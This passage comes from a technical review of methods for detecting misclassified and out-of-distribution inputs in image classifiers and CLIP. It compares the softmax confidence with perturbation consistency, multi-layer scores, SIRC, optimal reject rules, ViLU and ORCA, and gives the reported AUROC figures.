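Another way to look for information the softmax score misses is to change the image slightly and see whether the prediction stays the same. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a detector based on this idea in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018). They ran the classifier on the original image and on copies that were flipped, blurred, turned grey or changed in contrast and brightness. A small network received the highest logits from every copy and learned to predict whether the original answer was wrong. They reported better error detection than earlier methods on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

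Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a simpler version without a trained detector. They made six altered copies of each image by rotating it two degrees, brightening it, raising its contrast, adding faint noise, blurring it and compressing it. Their consistency score is

½ · (share of copies that keep the label) + ½ · (1 − average change in the MSP).

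If five of six copies keep the label and the MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than the MSP at ranking errors in every family of models. The largest test used 16 convolutional networks that were frozen except for the last layer, which was trained on the new data. The average AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for the MSP, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The gap was smaller for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for the MSP.

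Stability also added little to the softmax output. When Kalita and Singh added it to a model that already used the MSP and the margin γ (the top logit minus the second-highest), AUROC changed by only 0.001.

### Why the margin already predicts most flips

A short inequality explains this result. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered, and ‖Δ‖ its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The label can flip only if

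γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

To overtake the top class, a rival must gain at least γ on it, where the gain is the change in the rival's logit minus the change in the top class's logit. For a given length of Δ, the largest possible gain is √2 · ‖Δ‖, which occurs when the rival's logit rises, the top class's logit falls by the same amount, and no other logit changes.

For example, if the logits are 5, 3 and 0, the margin is 2. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 produces a tie at 4. This change has length √2, so both sides of the inequality equal 2, and no shorter change can flip the label.

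Whether altering an input flips its predicted label depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The original output already gives the margin, so testing altered copies can add information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same original logits.

Kalita and Singh checked this by sorting predictions into ten groups with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of only 0.515. Wrong predictions flip more often mainly because they have smaller margins. The check used only the size of the movement, not its direction, but adding label stability as well raised the AUROC of a margin-based model by just 0.003.

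The inequality can still save computation, because it can be used to certify a new image as stable without making altered copies of it. Kalita and Singh measured how far the logits moved on 1,000 unlabelled images and used the result to set a threshold on the margin. A new image above the threshold is certified, and the chance that an image is certified and then flips is at most 5%. About 23% of images passed, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. This filter uses only the margin, so its accuracy is no evidence that stability adds anything.

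Averaging the MSP over altered copies of an image worked better than checking whether the predictions for the copies agreed. For the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for the ordinary MSP. In a separate group of 13 models, both scored 0.865. The advantage of averaging over checking agreement may help explain why Bahat and Shakhnarovich got better results. Their detector received the logits from every copy, so it could learn to average them, while the consistency score measures only how much the predictions disagree. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different alterations and classifiers.

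### Noise and attacks

Consistency did better when the softmax output itself was corrupted. Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 19 kinds of image damage. Across all 19 kinds, consistency was slightly worse than the MSP, at 0.828 against 0.835. On the four kinds of noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The networks were badly overconfident on noisy images, with an average MSP 0.38 above their accuracy.

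Blurring was the most useful check. On noisy images, a score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes when the image is blurred probably depended on the noise.

An operator may struggle to use this gain, because it depends on training with labelled noisy images. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. On noisy images, AUROC rose by 0.13 when the training images had the same kind of noise, and by 0.067 when they had other kinds of noise. The gain was only 0.009 when the model was trained on clean images alone, and 0.002 when it was trained on every family of damage except noise.

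The MSP is even less reliable under deliberate attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes each pixel slightly to make a wrong class highly probable. When each pixel changed by at most 2 on the usual scale of 255, the MSP separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images usually scored higher than clean ones. Consistency reached 0.83, because the wrong answers tended to change when the image was altered again. Measuring how much the penultimate features moved under the same alterations gave 0.91.

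An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the wrong answer stable too. When Kalita and Singh added this goal to the attack, with pixel changes of up to 4, consistency's AUROC fell from 0.81 to as low as 0.09. But the attack then changed only 6% of predictions instead of 98%. They tested one such attack on four networks, so a stronger attack might achieve both goals.

The network's earlier layers provide a second check that doesn't rely on the final output. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, built a score called MACS from 13 layers of a VGG16 and 25 of a ViT-B/16. For each layer, MACS compresses the activations, sorts them into clusters and uses the training labels to estimate how likely each class is in each cluster. The score measures how closely the estimates at each layer match the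 usual pattern for the predicted class. It is low if the final answer is "cat" but the estimates from earlier layers don't match the usual pattern for cats.

The table compares its AUROC with the MSP's for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The first row covers ordinary errors, and the others show how well the scores separate normal images from successfully attacked ones.

| Task | MSP, VGG16 | MACS, VGG16 | MSP, ViT-B/16 | MACS, ViT-B/16 |
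|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Basic iterative attack | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| PGD attack | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

In these tests, the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks made the wrong class only slightly more probable than the next one, so the MSP was low and detected them well. The other two attacks produced confident errors, which the MSP could barely distinguish from normal images and MACS detected far better.

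Capelli and colleagues found one small advantage for MACS on ordinary errors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, MACS accepted 63% of the wrong ones on VGG16 (against 65% for the MSP) and 55% on ViT-B/16 (against 57%). These figures are for MACS alone, so its lower AUROC doesn't rule out a gain from combining it with the MSP, especially since MACS uses layers that CANARY ignores.

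## Why is it hard to catch errors and novel inputs with one score?

An ordinary error usually comes from an input that lies between known classes. A novel input may lie there too, but it may also lie far from every class or well inside one. A low MSP catches inputs between classes. A large distance from the training data catches some of the novel inputs, but it also flags unusual members of a known class that the classifier gets right.

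Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs are single numbers, with each class following its own bell curve. Suppose the classes are equally common, with centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The table describes four inputs to a classifier that always picks the more probable class.

| Input | Probability of error | Density of familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
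| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.027 |
| 8 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000000003 |

An exact maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals one minus the probability of error. Of these inputs, it is highest at 8, so a detector that flags low MSPs would flag 8 last, even though there are practically no training examples there. A detector that flags rare inputs catches 8, but it also ranks 4 as more suspicious than 0. The classifier is almost never wrong at 4 and can only guess at 0. Neither detector flags a novel input that happens to fall at 2.

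It makes some sense for both detectors to flag 0, because it is ambiguous and fairly rare. Zhu and colleagues attribute the MSP's strength as a baseline for both tasks to this overlap. How much the overlap helps depends on where the novel inputs fall. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a classifier that judges whether a recording of brain activity is normal. The classifier's performance dropped almost to chance on novel recordings, yet the mix of familiar and novel recordings was similar at every level of MSP.

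### Novelty scores can hide ordinary errors

Many scores for detecting novel inputs don't use the softmax. The energy score, for example, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Logits of 10, 9 and 0 give an energy score of 10.3 and a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.73, while logits of 6, 0 and 0 give 6.0 and 0.995. The energy score ranks the first prediction as safer because its logits are larger, even though its top two classes have similar logits. Large logits may indicate that the input is familiar, but they don't show which class is right.

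Zhu and colleagues tested several of these methods on ordinary errors. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.13 | 84.91 | 93.14 | 88.50 |
| Largest logit | 85.00 | 77.73 | 90.60 | 85.62 |
| Energy | 84.72 | 76.80 | 90.47 | 85.05 |
| ReAct | 79.86 | 74.87 | 92.16 | 85.43 |
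| ODIN | 79.45 | 68.95 | 74.70 | 81.02 |
| LogitNorm | 88.82 | 79.56 | 91.06 | 82.23 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.02 | 83.81 | 93.09 | 86.36 |

ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the logits, and ODIN adjusts the softmax temperature and the input image. During training, LogitNorm fixes the overall size of the logits, and outlier exposure teaches the network to give low confidence to outside images. Every method did worse than the MSP on all four classifiers, though outlier exposure came very close on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet.

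The energy score, the largest logit and ODIN don't change the classifier's predictions, so their losses come entirely from worse ranking. The two training methods are harder to compare because they also lowered the ResNet-110's accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 73% to about 72% and 71%. ODIN's large losses may come from its settings, since it let through fewer errors than the MSP when Dadalto and colleagues tuned it on the classifier's errors.

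Distance-based scores have the same weakness. Granese and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class centres, allowing for the spread of the data. Its AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-100 was 82.6 in one setting and 50 in another, compared with 86.9 for the MSP.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* how a score can get better at novelty detection by getting worse at error detection. The usual novelty test compares novel inputs with all familiar ones, including those the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 19% of familiar inputs wrong, and a score separates novel inputs from right answers with an AUROC of 0.91 but from wrong answers with only 0.50. The overall AUROC is 0.81 × 0.91 + 0.19 × 0.50 = 0.83. Another score that assigns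 higher confidence to the wrong answers might raise the 0.50 to 0.80, and the overall figure to 0.89, without separating novel inputs from right answers any better.

Xia and Bouganis found this pattern when they compared the energy score with the MSP on a ResNet-50. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) shows that there is room for such gains. On CIFAR-10, all the novelty detectors it compared separated novel images from correctly classified ones much better than from misclassified ones.

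### The best rule for both tasks

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the best rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer on a familiar input and c for referring a familiar input to a person. Let k be the extra penalty for answering a novel input instead of referring it, and π the share of inputs that are novel.

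Answering instead of referring adds e(x) − c to the expected penalty if the input x is familiar, and k if it is novel. The system should therefore refer x when

(1 − π) · p_familiar(x) · [e(x) − c] + π · p_novel(x) · k > 0,

where the two densities give how common x is among familiar and among novel inputs. Dividing by (1 − π) · p_familiar(x) gives

e(x) + k · [π / (1 − π)] · g(x) > c,

where g(x) = p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x) is the likelihood ratio.

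Suppose c is 0.1, k is 1 and 5% of inputs are novel. The weight on g(x) is then 0.053. An input with an error probability of 0.06 and a likelihood ratio of 1 has a total of 0.113, so the system refers it, even though neither term reaches 0.1 alone.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the same form of rule in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* by limiting the share of inputs the system may refer. If novel inputs carry no penalty, the rule reduces to Chow's rule and depends only on e(x). If only novelty matters, it depends only on g(x).

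One score is enough in principle. If answering a novel input is as bad as any other error, and every referral has the same penalty, the rule refers an input when its overall probability of a wrong answer exceeds c. With ρ for π / (1 − π) · g(x), that probability is

(e(x) + ρ) / (1 + ρ),

which is 0.107 in the example. The difficulty is that labelled training data can be used to estimate e(x), but they contain no examples of novel inputs from which to estimate g(x) or π.

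Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, remove the need for π by changing the goal. The operator sets a minimum share t of familiar inputs to accept. The rule then minimizes a weighted sum of the error rate among accepted familiar inputs and the share of novel inputs accepted. If α is the weight on novel inputs, the system should rank inputs by

e(x) + [α · t / (1 − α)] · g(x).

With equal weights and a t of 0.9, the factor in front of g(x) is 0.9. This version still requires the likelihood ratio.

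They also prove that no learning algorithm trained only on familiar data can come close to the best rule for every possible kind of novel input. In the bell-curve example, novel inputs might fall near 8 in one hospital and near −8 in another. If both hospitals have the same training data, an algorithm trained only on that data will produce the same detector for both. Detectors trained only on familiar data therefore rely on an assumption about novelty, usually that novel inputs lie where familiar ones are rare.

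In a small synthetic test in the 2023 paper, combining the two terms worked better than using either alone. The system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. With the likelihood ratio alone, 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs were misclassified, compared with 13.3% for the weighted sum. No threshold on the error probability alone met both requirements.

### SIRC: raising the doubt when features look unusual

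A year before these derivations, Xia and Bouganis had proposed a practical way to combine two scores, called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). With the MSP as the main score, it computes

confidence = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + e^(−b(s − a))).

Here s is a score computed from the penultimate features, and it tends to be lower for novel inputs. It can be either the total size of the activations or the residual with its sign reversed, where the residual is the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. The value of a is three standard deviations below the average s on familiar data, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

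When s is average, the second bracket is 1.05, so SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as the MSP does. When s is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4. This raises the doubt for an image with an MSP of 0.95 from 0.05 to 0.42, about the same as for an image with an average s and an MSP of 0.60.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with nine sets of novel images. The table gives the percentage of each group that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of right answers, so lower is better. Near-ImageNet contains similar ImageNet classes that were not in the training set. The ViM score adds energy and the residual.

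| Score | Ordinary errors | Novel, average of nine sets | Near-ImageNet | iNaturalist (nature) | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 56.8 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 29.1 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 80.3 | 57.0 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Residual | 96.5 | 79.0 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 33.6 | 19.8 | 11.0 |

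SIRC accepted fewer novel images than the MSP on average and no more ordinary errors. Its gains came mostly from sets that look very different from the training data, such as textures and noise. It didn't help on Near-ImageNet or iNaturalist, where the residual alone was worse than random guessing. The residual did little harm to SIRC on those two sets, but ViM, which adds the residual instead of multiplying by it, did much worse than the MSP on both.

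The MSP remained the best choice when ordinary errors were much more common or serious than novel inputs. SIRC did better than the MSP for most other mixtures.

The multiplication also makes SIRC prone to missing novel images that have a very high MSP. If a novel image has an MSP of 0.9999, its doubt is only 0.0001 before the multiplication. Its feature score would have to be about nine standard deviations below average for SIRC to give it the same score as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.95. The best rule, by contrast, refers any input with a high enough likelihood ratio, even if e(x) is zero.

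### How much the likelihood ratio is worth

In 2024, Franc and colleagues compared SIRC with the weighted sum on an ImageNet ResNet-50. They estimated g(x) by training a simple model to distinguish familiar from novel images using penultimate-layer features, and used 1 − MSP for e(x). Both SIRC and the sum used these same estimates. The table gives the mean of two percentages, the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of novel images accepted, averaged over all thresholds. Lower values are better.

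| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Likelihood ratio alone | 14.14 | 14.04 | 11.22 | 11.75 | 14.00 |
| SIRC, standard settings | 13.24 | 10.94 | 6.39 | 10.49 | 8.59 |
| Sum, weight from the formula | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.37 |
| SIRC, tuned on the test data | 6.59 | 6.61 | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |
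| Sum, tuned on the test data | 5.88 | 6.67 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 5.82 |

On SSB-hard, the sum had less than half the loss of either of its parts. It also beat SIRC everywhere with settings an operator could use. With the best settings for each, the two were much closer, and SIRC was slightly better on NINCO. Much of SIRC's disadvantage therefore came from its standard settings.

These results depend on unusually good information, because the model that estimated g(x) had trained on novel images from the same collection as the test images. Franc and colleagues also offer a more practical method, POSCOD, which learns the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel images, such as an operator might record during use. With a half-and-half mixture, its losses were between 4.16 and 7.44 on the five sets, about as good as with pure novel examples. But the novel images in the mixture again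 came from the same collection as the test images. When they replaced the learned ratio with existing novelty scores, the sum no longer beat SIRC consistently.

Narasimhan and colleagues also found that a poor estimate can cancel the advantage of the right formula. They tested their version of the rule on ImageNet without any novel training images. With the residual as its input, the rule beat the matching version of SIRC on five of eight novel sets and lost on the other three. With the size of the activations instead, it did worse than the plain MSP on all eight.

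### When two inputs have the same features

Suppose a novel input and a correctly classified one have the same penultimate features. The last layer gives both the same logits, so their MSPs and energy scores are equal. Both are also the same distance from any given training example in feature space. A trained head, SIRC or POSCOD must also give both the same score, because each computes it from the same numbers, so more training examples or a better formula cannot separate the two inputs.

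A network can produce such pairs because training rewards it only for telling its own classes apart. A network that sorts lemons from limes could do so by colour alone, and a yellow tennis ball would then have the features of a lemon. Suppose 30% of novel inputs are distributed in feature space exactly like right answers. The highest AUROC that any detector using those features can reach for novel inputs against right answers is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which requires separating the other 70% perfectly.

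Exact matches are probably rare when the features consist of hundreds of numbers. But a small difference may be no more useful in practice than an exact match if familiar inputs of the same class differ from one another just as much, and no example shows which differences matter.

The softmax can lose the distinction between novel and familiar inputs even when the features keep it. Narasimhan and colleagues examine the case where a class is missing from training. Suppose an image is a meerkat with probability 0.90, a bear with 0.09 and an ape with 0.01. If the training data contain only bears and apes, an exact softmax rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and gives "bear" 0.90. It gives the same output for an image that is a bear with probability 0.90 and an ape with 0.10. The answer "bear" is right 9% of the time for the first image and 90% for the second, but no temperature or threshold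 can separate them because their softmax outputs are identical.

CANARY's residual distance can help in such a case, but not with the lemon and the tennis ball.

### What could separate them

The limit applies to a given set of features, so a detector can avoid it by using features in which the two inputs differ. Earlier layers may still contain information about the tennis ball's texture that the last layers have discarded, and a network trained for a broader purpose may keep that information through its last layer.

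Training the whole network on outside examples, such as tennis balls, can teach it to keep the features that distinguish them from the known classes. Training only a detector on frozen features can teach the detector which existing differences matter, but it can't add differences the features lack. In either case, the examples have to resemble the novel inputs that arrive later.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-100 classifier and 300,000 outside images. They measured combined risk, where lower is better. On resized pictures of scenes, the MSP's risk was 0.392, and training with the outside images lowered it to 0.187. On pictures of house numbers, the same training lowered the risk only from 0.318 to 0.289, while their rule that uses no outside images reached 0.204.

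The effect of training on outside images also depends on how the network learns from them. Outlier exposure lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC for CIFAR-100 errors by about one point. OpenMix, which Zhu and colleagues designed for error detection, blends outside images with familiar ones and raised the AUROC by about one point.

A separate model can keep information that the classifier does not need for its own task. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, the system combines a generative model, which learns what familiar recordings look like, with an estimate of the classifier's uncertainty. Either one can stop the system from answering. This is simple to run and shows the operator why a case was referred, but it can miss cases where both give only moderate warnings. The earlier input with terms of 0.06 and 0.053 would pass two separate thresholds of 0.1,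 but it would be referred if the terms were added together.

Changing the label set can help with some novel inputs. If "tennis ball" becomes a class, training rewards the network for telling tennis balls from lemons. An image that still looks like both should then get a low MSP, as an ordinary ambiguous input does. This requires labelled tennis balls, so it works only for kinds of novelty that the operator can name in advance. A broader label can also help. A grapefruit is novel to the lemon-and-lime classifier, but "citrus fruit" would be a correct label for it.

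### The best novelty score depends on the network

If the features set the limit, the best novelty score should change with the network that produces them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested this with 22 scores. The classifiers used either a VGG-13 trained from scratch or a pretrained ViT, and were trained on four data sets of small images. For the VGG-13, the study also compared ordinary training with DeVries and Taylor's method and with Deep Gamblers.

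The novel image sets fell into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data, as measured by CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Novelty tests used only correctly classified familiar images, so a score could not do better by giving high confidence to misclassified ones. The table shows which scores were most often among the best.

| Task | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
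| Ordinary errors | softmax scores and trained heads | softmax scores |
| Near novel inputs | energy and largest logit | no single family |
| Middle | energy, and distances to class prototypes and decision boundaries | reconstruction error |
| Far | distances to prototypes, boundaries and neighbours | residuals and a likelihood-based score |

Softmax scores were best at detecting ordinary errors on both networks, but the best scores for novel inputs depended on the network and the distance. An operator who replaces a convolutional network with a transformer can probably keep the MSP for errors, but should choose the novelty score again.

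Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the difference to how tightly the features cluster. In the VGG-13, the features of each class's training images lie close to their class average, and these averages line up with the weights of the last layer. On their measure of misalignment, the VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the ViT between 0.85 and 1.27. Distances to prototypes and boundaries tended to work better where clusters were tight. The two networks differ in both pretraining and design, so this comparison cannot show which is responsible. But training alone can change which detector works best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 models with different training recipes, in which no detector was best for every recipe.

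They also tried to choose detection scores for a new network without using any novel images. They trained a predictor on eight measurements of the VGG-13 classifiers' features and used it to pick about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. The best of the picked scores fell short of the best of all 22 by an average of 0.93 AUGRC for near inputs, 0.88 for middle inputs and 0.50 for far inputs. Using the strongest single score every time gave average shortfalls of 2.08, 3.56 and 2.57.

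Part of that advantage comes from having eight attempts, since random lists of the same size had shortfalls of 1.46, 1.38 and 1.43. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, the predictor's lists did about as well as random ones. An operator without novel examples also wouldn't know which score on the list to use.

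## Do trained detectors gain more on vision-language and language models?

The classifiers in the previous sections learned from labelled examples of the task they perform. Vision-language and language models learn from general collections of images and text, and people then apply them to tasks the models weren't trained on. This could help a trained detector in two ways. First, the model's softmax was never fitted to the task, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) may be a weaker baseline. Second, the model hasn't memorized the task's labelled examples, so it gets many of them wrong, which gives the detector far more errors to learn from than an ordinary classifier would.

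### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and texts into vectors called embeddings. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiplies it by 100 to get a logit, and applies the softmax to the logits. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the MSP, which papers on CLIP often call Maximum Concept Matching.

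Suppose the list has only two classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "Siberian husky" and 0.28 to "Eskimo dog". The logits are 30 and 28, so the MSP is 0.88. If the second class were "teapot", with a similarity of 0.15, the MSP for the same image would be above 0.999999. The score therefore depends on the class names the user chooses as well as on the image.

### A head that reads the class names

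Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, train a detector on CLIP's embeddings and leave CLIP itself unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Take the embedding of the image and the embedding of the predicted class name.
2. Compare the image with every class name using learned weights, and average the names' embeddings in proportion to how well they match. This step is called cross-attention. If an image resembles both a husky and an Eskimo dog, the average reflects both names.
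3. Pass the three vectors through a small network with four layers, which outputs the probability that the prediction is wrong.

The training target y is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With ŷ for the network's output, the loss for one example is

−[w · y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)], where w = ln(1 + right / wrong).

The weight w depends on the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the current batch. If CLIP is right on 90% of the batch, each error has a weight of 2.3, which partly makes up for errors being rare.

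Lafon and colleagues trained and tested a separate ViLU on each of 13 image collections. The table shows results for seven of them, in percent. The image-only head uses the same kind of network, but its only input is the image embedding, and it is trained to predict the size of the classifier's loss. The false-positive rate is the share of one group (right or wrong predictions) that falls on the wrong side of a threshold set to put 95% of the other group on the correct side, so lower is better.

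| Data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, image-only head | AUROC, ViLU | False-positive rate, MSP | False-positive rate, ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 52.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 | 67.3 | 35.4 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.1 | 89.8 | 96.7 | 68.7 | 18.2 |
| Flowers102 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 | 68.0 | 5.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.2 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 59.9 | 24.5 |
| Food101 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 94.8 | 63.3 | 28.5 |
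| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 | 71.3 | 47.4 |

ViLU raised AUROC by 7 to 12 points on these sets, while ConfidNet gained less than one point in its original tests. ViLU also ranked first on the other six, which cover aircraft, satellite images, cars, textures, scenes and human actions. Its average false-positive rate over all 13 sets was 40.7 points below the MSP's, which implies that the rate fell from about 78% to 37% on those six sets.

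A weak baseline explains part of this. On ImageNet, ViLU's gain was smaller for networks whose MSP was already good. CANARY's gains also shrank when the MSP improved.

| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ViLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.8 | 89.5 | 8.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.0 | 90.3 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.9 | 91.2 | 8.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 90.7 | 6.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 86.8 | 91.3 | 4.5 |

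An unsuitable temperature is probably not the MSP's main weakness. Fitting the temperature raised the MSP's average AUROC over the 13 sets only from 81.8 to 82.0. However, Lafon and colleagues fitted it for calibration, and a temperature chosen for ranking might do better.

### More errors, or more knowledge of the task?

The number of errors a detector trains on also seems to matter. ViLU overtook the MSP on ImageNet with 2.5% of the training images, or about 32 per class. CLIP gets roughly 40% of ImageNet wrong, so even this sample contains about 13,000 errors, compared with about 2,000 for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100.

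The choice of training target supports this explanation. ConfidNet, which had few errors to learn from, did better with a graded target than with right-or-wrong labels. ViLU did better with right-or-wrong labels, which gave an AUROC of 88.6 on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 for predicting the size of the loss. ViLU's head may not need the extra detail in a graded target because it has many errors to learn from.

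But the labels that show which of CLIP's answers are wrong also give the right answers. A head trained on labelled flowers can learn to recognize the flowers and flag CLIP's answer when it disagrees. The same labels could have trained a better flower classifier. Lafon and colleagues do not compare against such a classifier, so although their results show that ViLU finds CLIP's mistakes, they do not show that this is the best use of the labels.

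Tests with parts of ViLU removed show how much the head can learn from a fixed list of classes. These are the AUROCs:

| Inputs to the head | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 96.4 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| Image and predicted name | 97.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Image and attention over all names | 97.7 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| All three | 98.3 | 89.5 | 95.2 |
| MSP, for comparison | 89.9 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

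On ImageNet, attention over all the class names added only 0.7 points to a head that already had the predicted name. The list of classes is fixed, so the network can learn during training which classes CLIP confuses.

CC12M consists of web images and their captions. CLIP has to match each image to its own caption among 1,024 candidates, which change from batch to batch, so a head can't memorize a class list. ViLU still beat the MSP by 6.4 points, and almost all of that gain came from attention over the candidates. With 32,768 candidates, ViLU stayed ahead, with an AUROC of 91.1 against 83.7. It therefore learns something more general than which classes are hard, at least for captions from the same source.

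### ViLU on data it was not trained on

To test transfer, Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M and applied it to 12 of the image collections without further training. They also gave this version the MSP as an input. Its average false-positive rate was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the MSP alone. They write that ViLU wins consistently on all 12 sets, but in their table it is ahead on eight and behind on four. On cars it was much worse, at 84.1% against 73.4%. Most of the average gain comes from Caltech101, where ViLU's rate was 48.8% and the MSP's was 68.7%. Without that set, the average gain is 0.3 points.

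Training on a mixture of the 12 collections lowered the average to 63.1%, but ViLU was still worse than the MSP on five of them. On Oxford Pets, its rate was 72.1%, compared with 24.5% when trained on pets alone.

A ViLU head trained on ImageNet transferred well to ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, where its rate was 54.8% against the MSP's 71.7%. On sketches of the same classes, it was slightly worse than the MSP, at 73.1% against 70.9%. With five labelled sketches per class, its rate fell to 54.4%. An operator can therefore expect a large gain from ViLU with some labels for the new task, but has little reason to prefer it to the MSP without them.

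### Asking about parts instead of whole objects

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) presents ORCA, a method that looks for better evidence of mistakes in CLIP without training a detector. ORCA describes each class by a list of visual concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. The language model GPT-3.5 suggested the concepts for the smaller data sets.

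If each class has ten concepts, ORCA ranks the concepts of all classes by their similarity to the image and keeps the top ten. It predicts the class with the most concepts among them and uses that class's share of the ten as its confidence. If seven belong to "camel" and three to "horse", ORCA predicts "camel" with a confidence of 0.7. A second version gives more weight to concepts near the top of the ranking.

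In one example, CLIP confidently labels a ship "automobile" because the picture contains a road. The top concepts include "four wheels" from "automobile" but also "cargo area" and "trailer" from "truck", so ORCA's confidence is low. A person can read these concepts and see what misled CLIP.

ORCA changes the predictions as well as the scores, so comparing it with ordinary CLIP mixes two effects. A fairer baseline is DescCLIP, an earlier method that averages the similarities of the same concepts for each class and then applies the softmax. The table gives results in percent for ViT-B/32 and uses ORCA's weighted version.

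| Data | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, DescCLIP | Accuracy, ORCA | AUROC, CLIP's MSP | AUROC, DescCLIP's MSP | AUROC, ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet | 58.4 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 41.1 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 77.6 |
| RESISC45 (satellite) | 55.6 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

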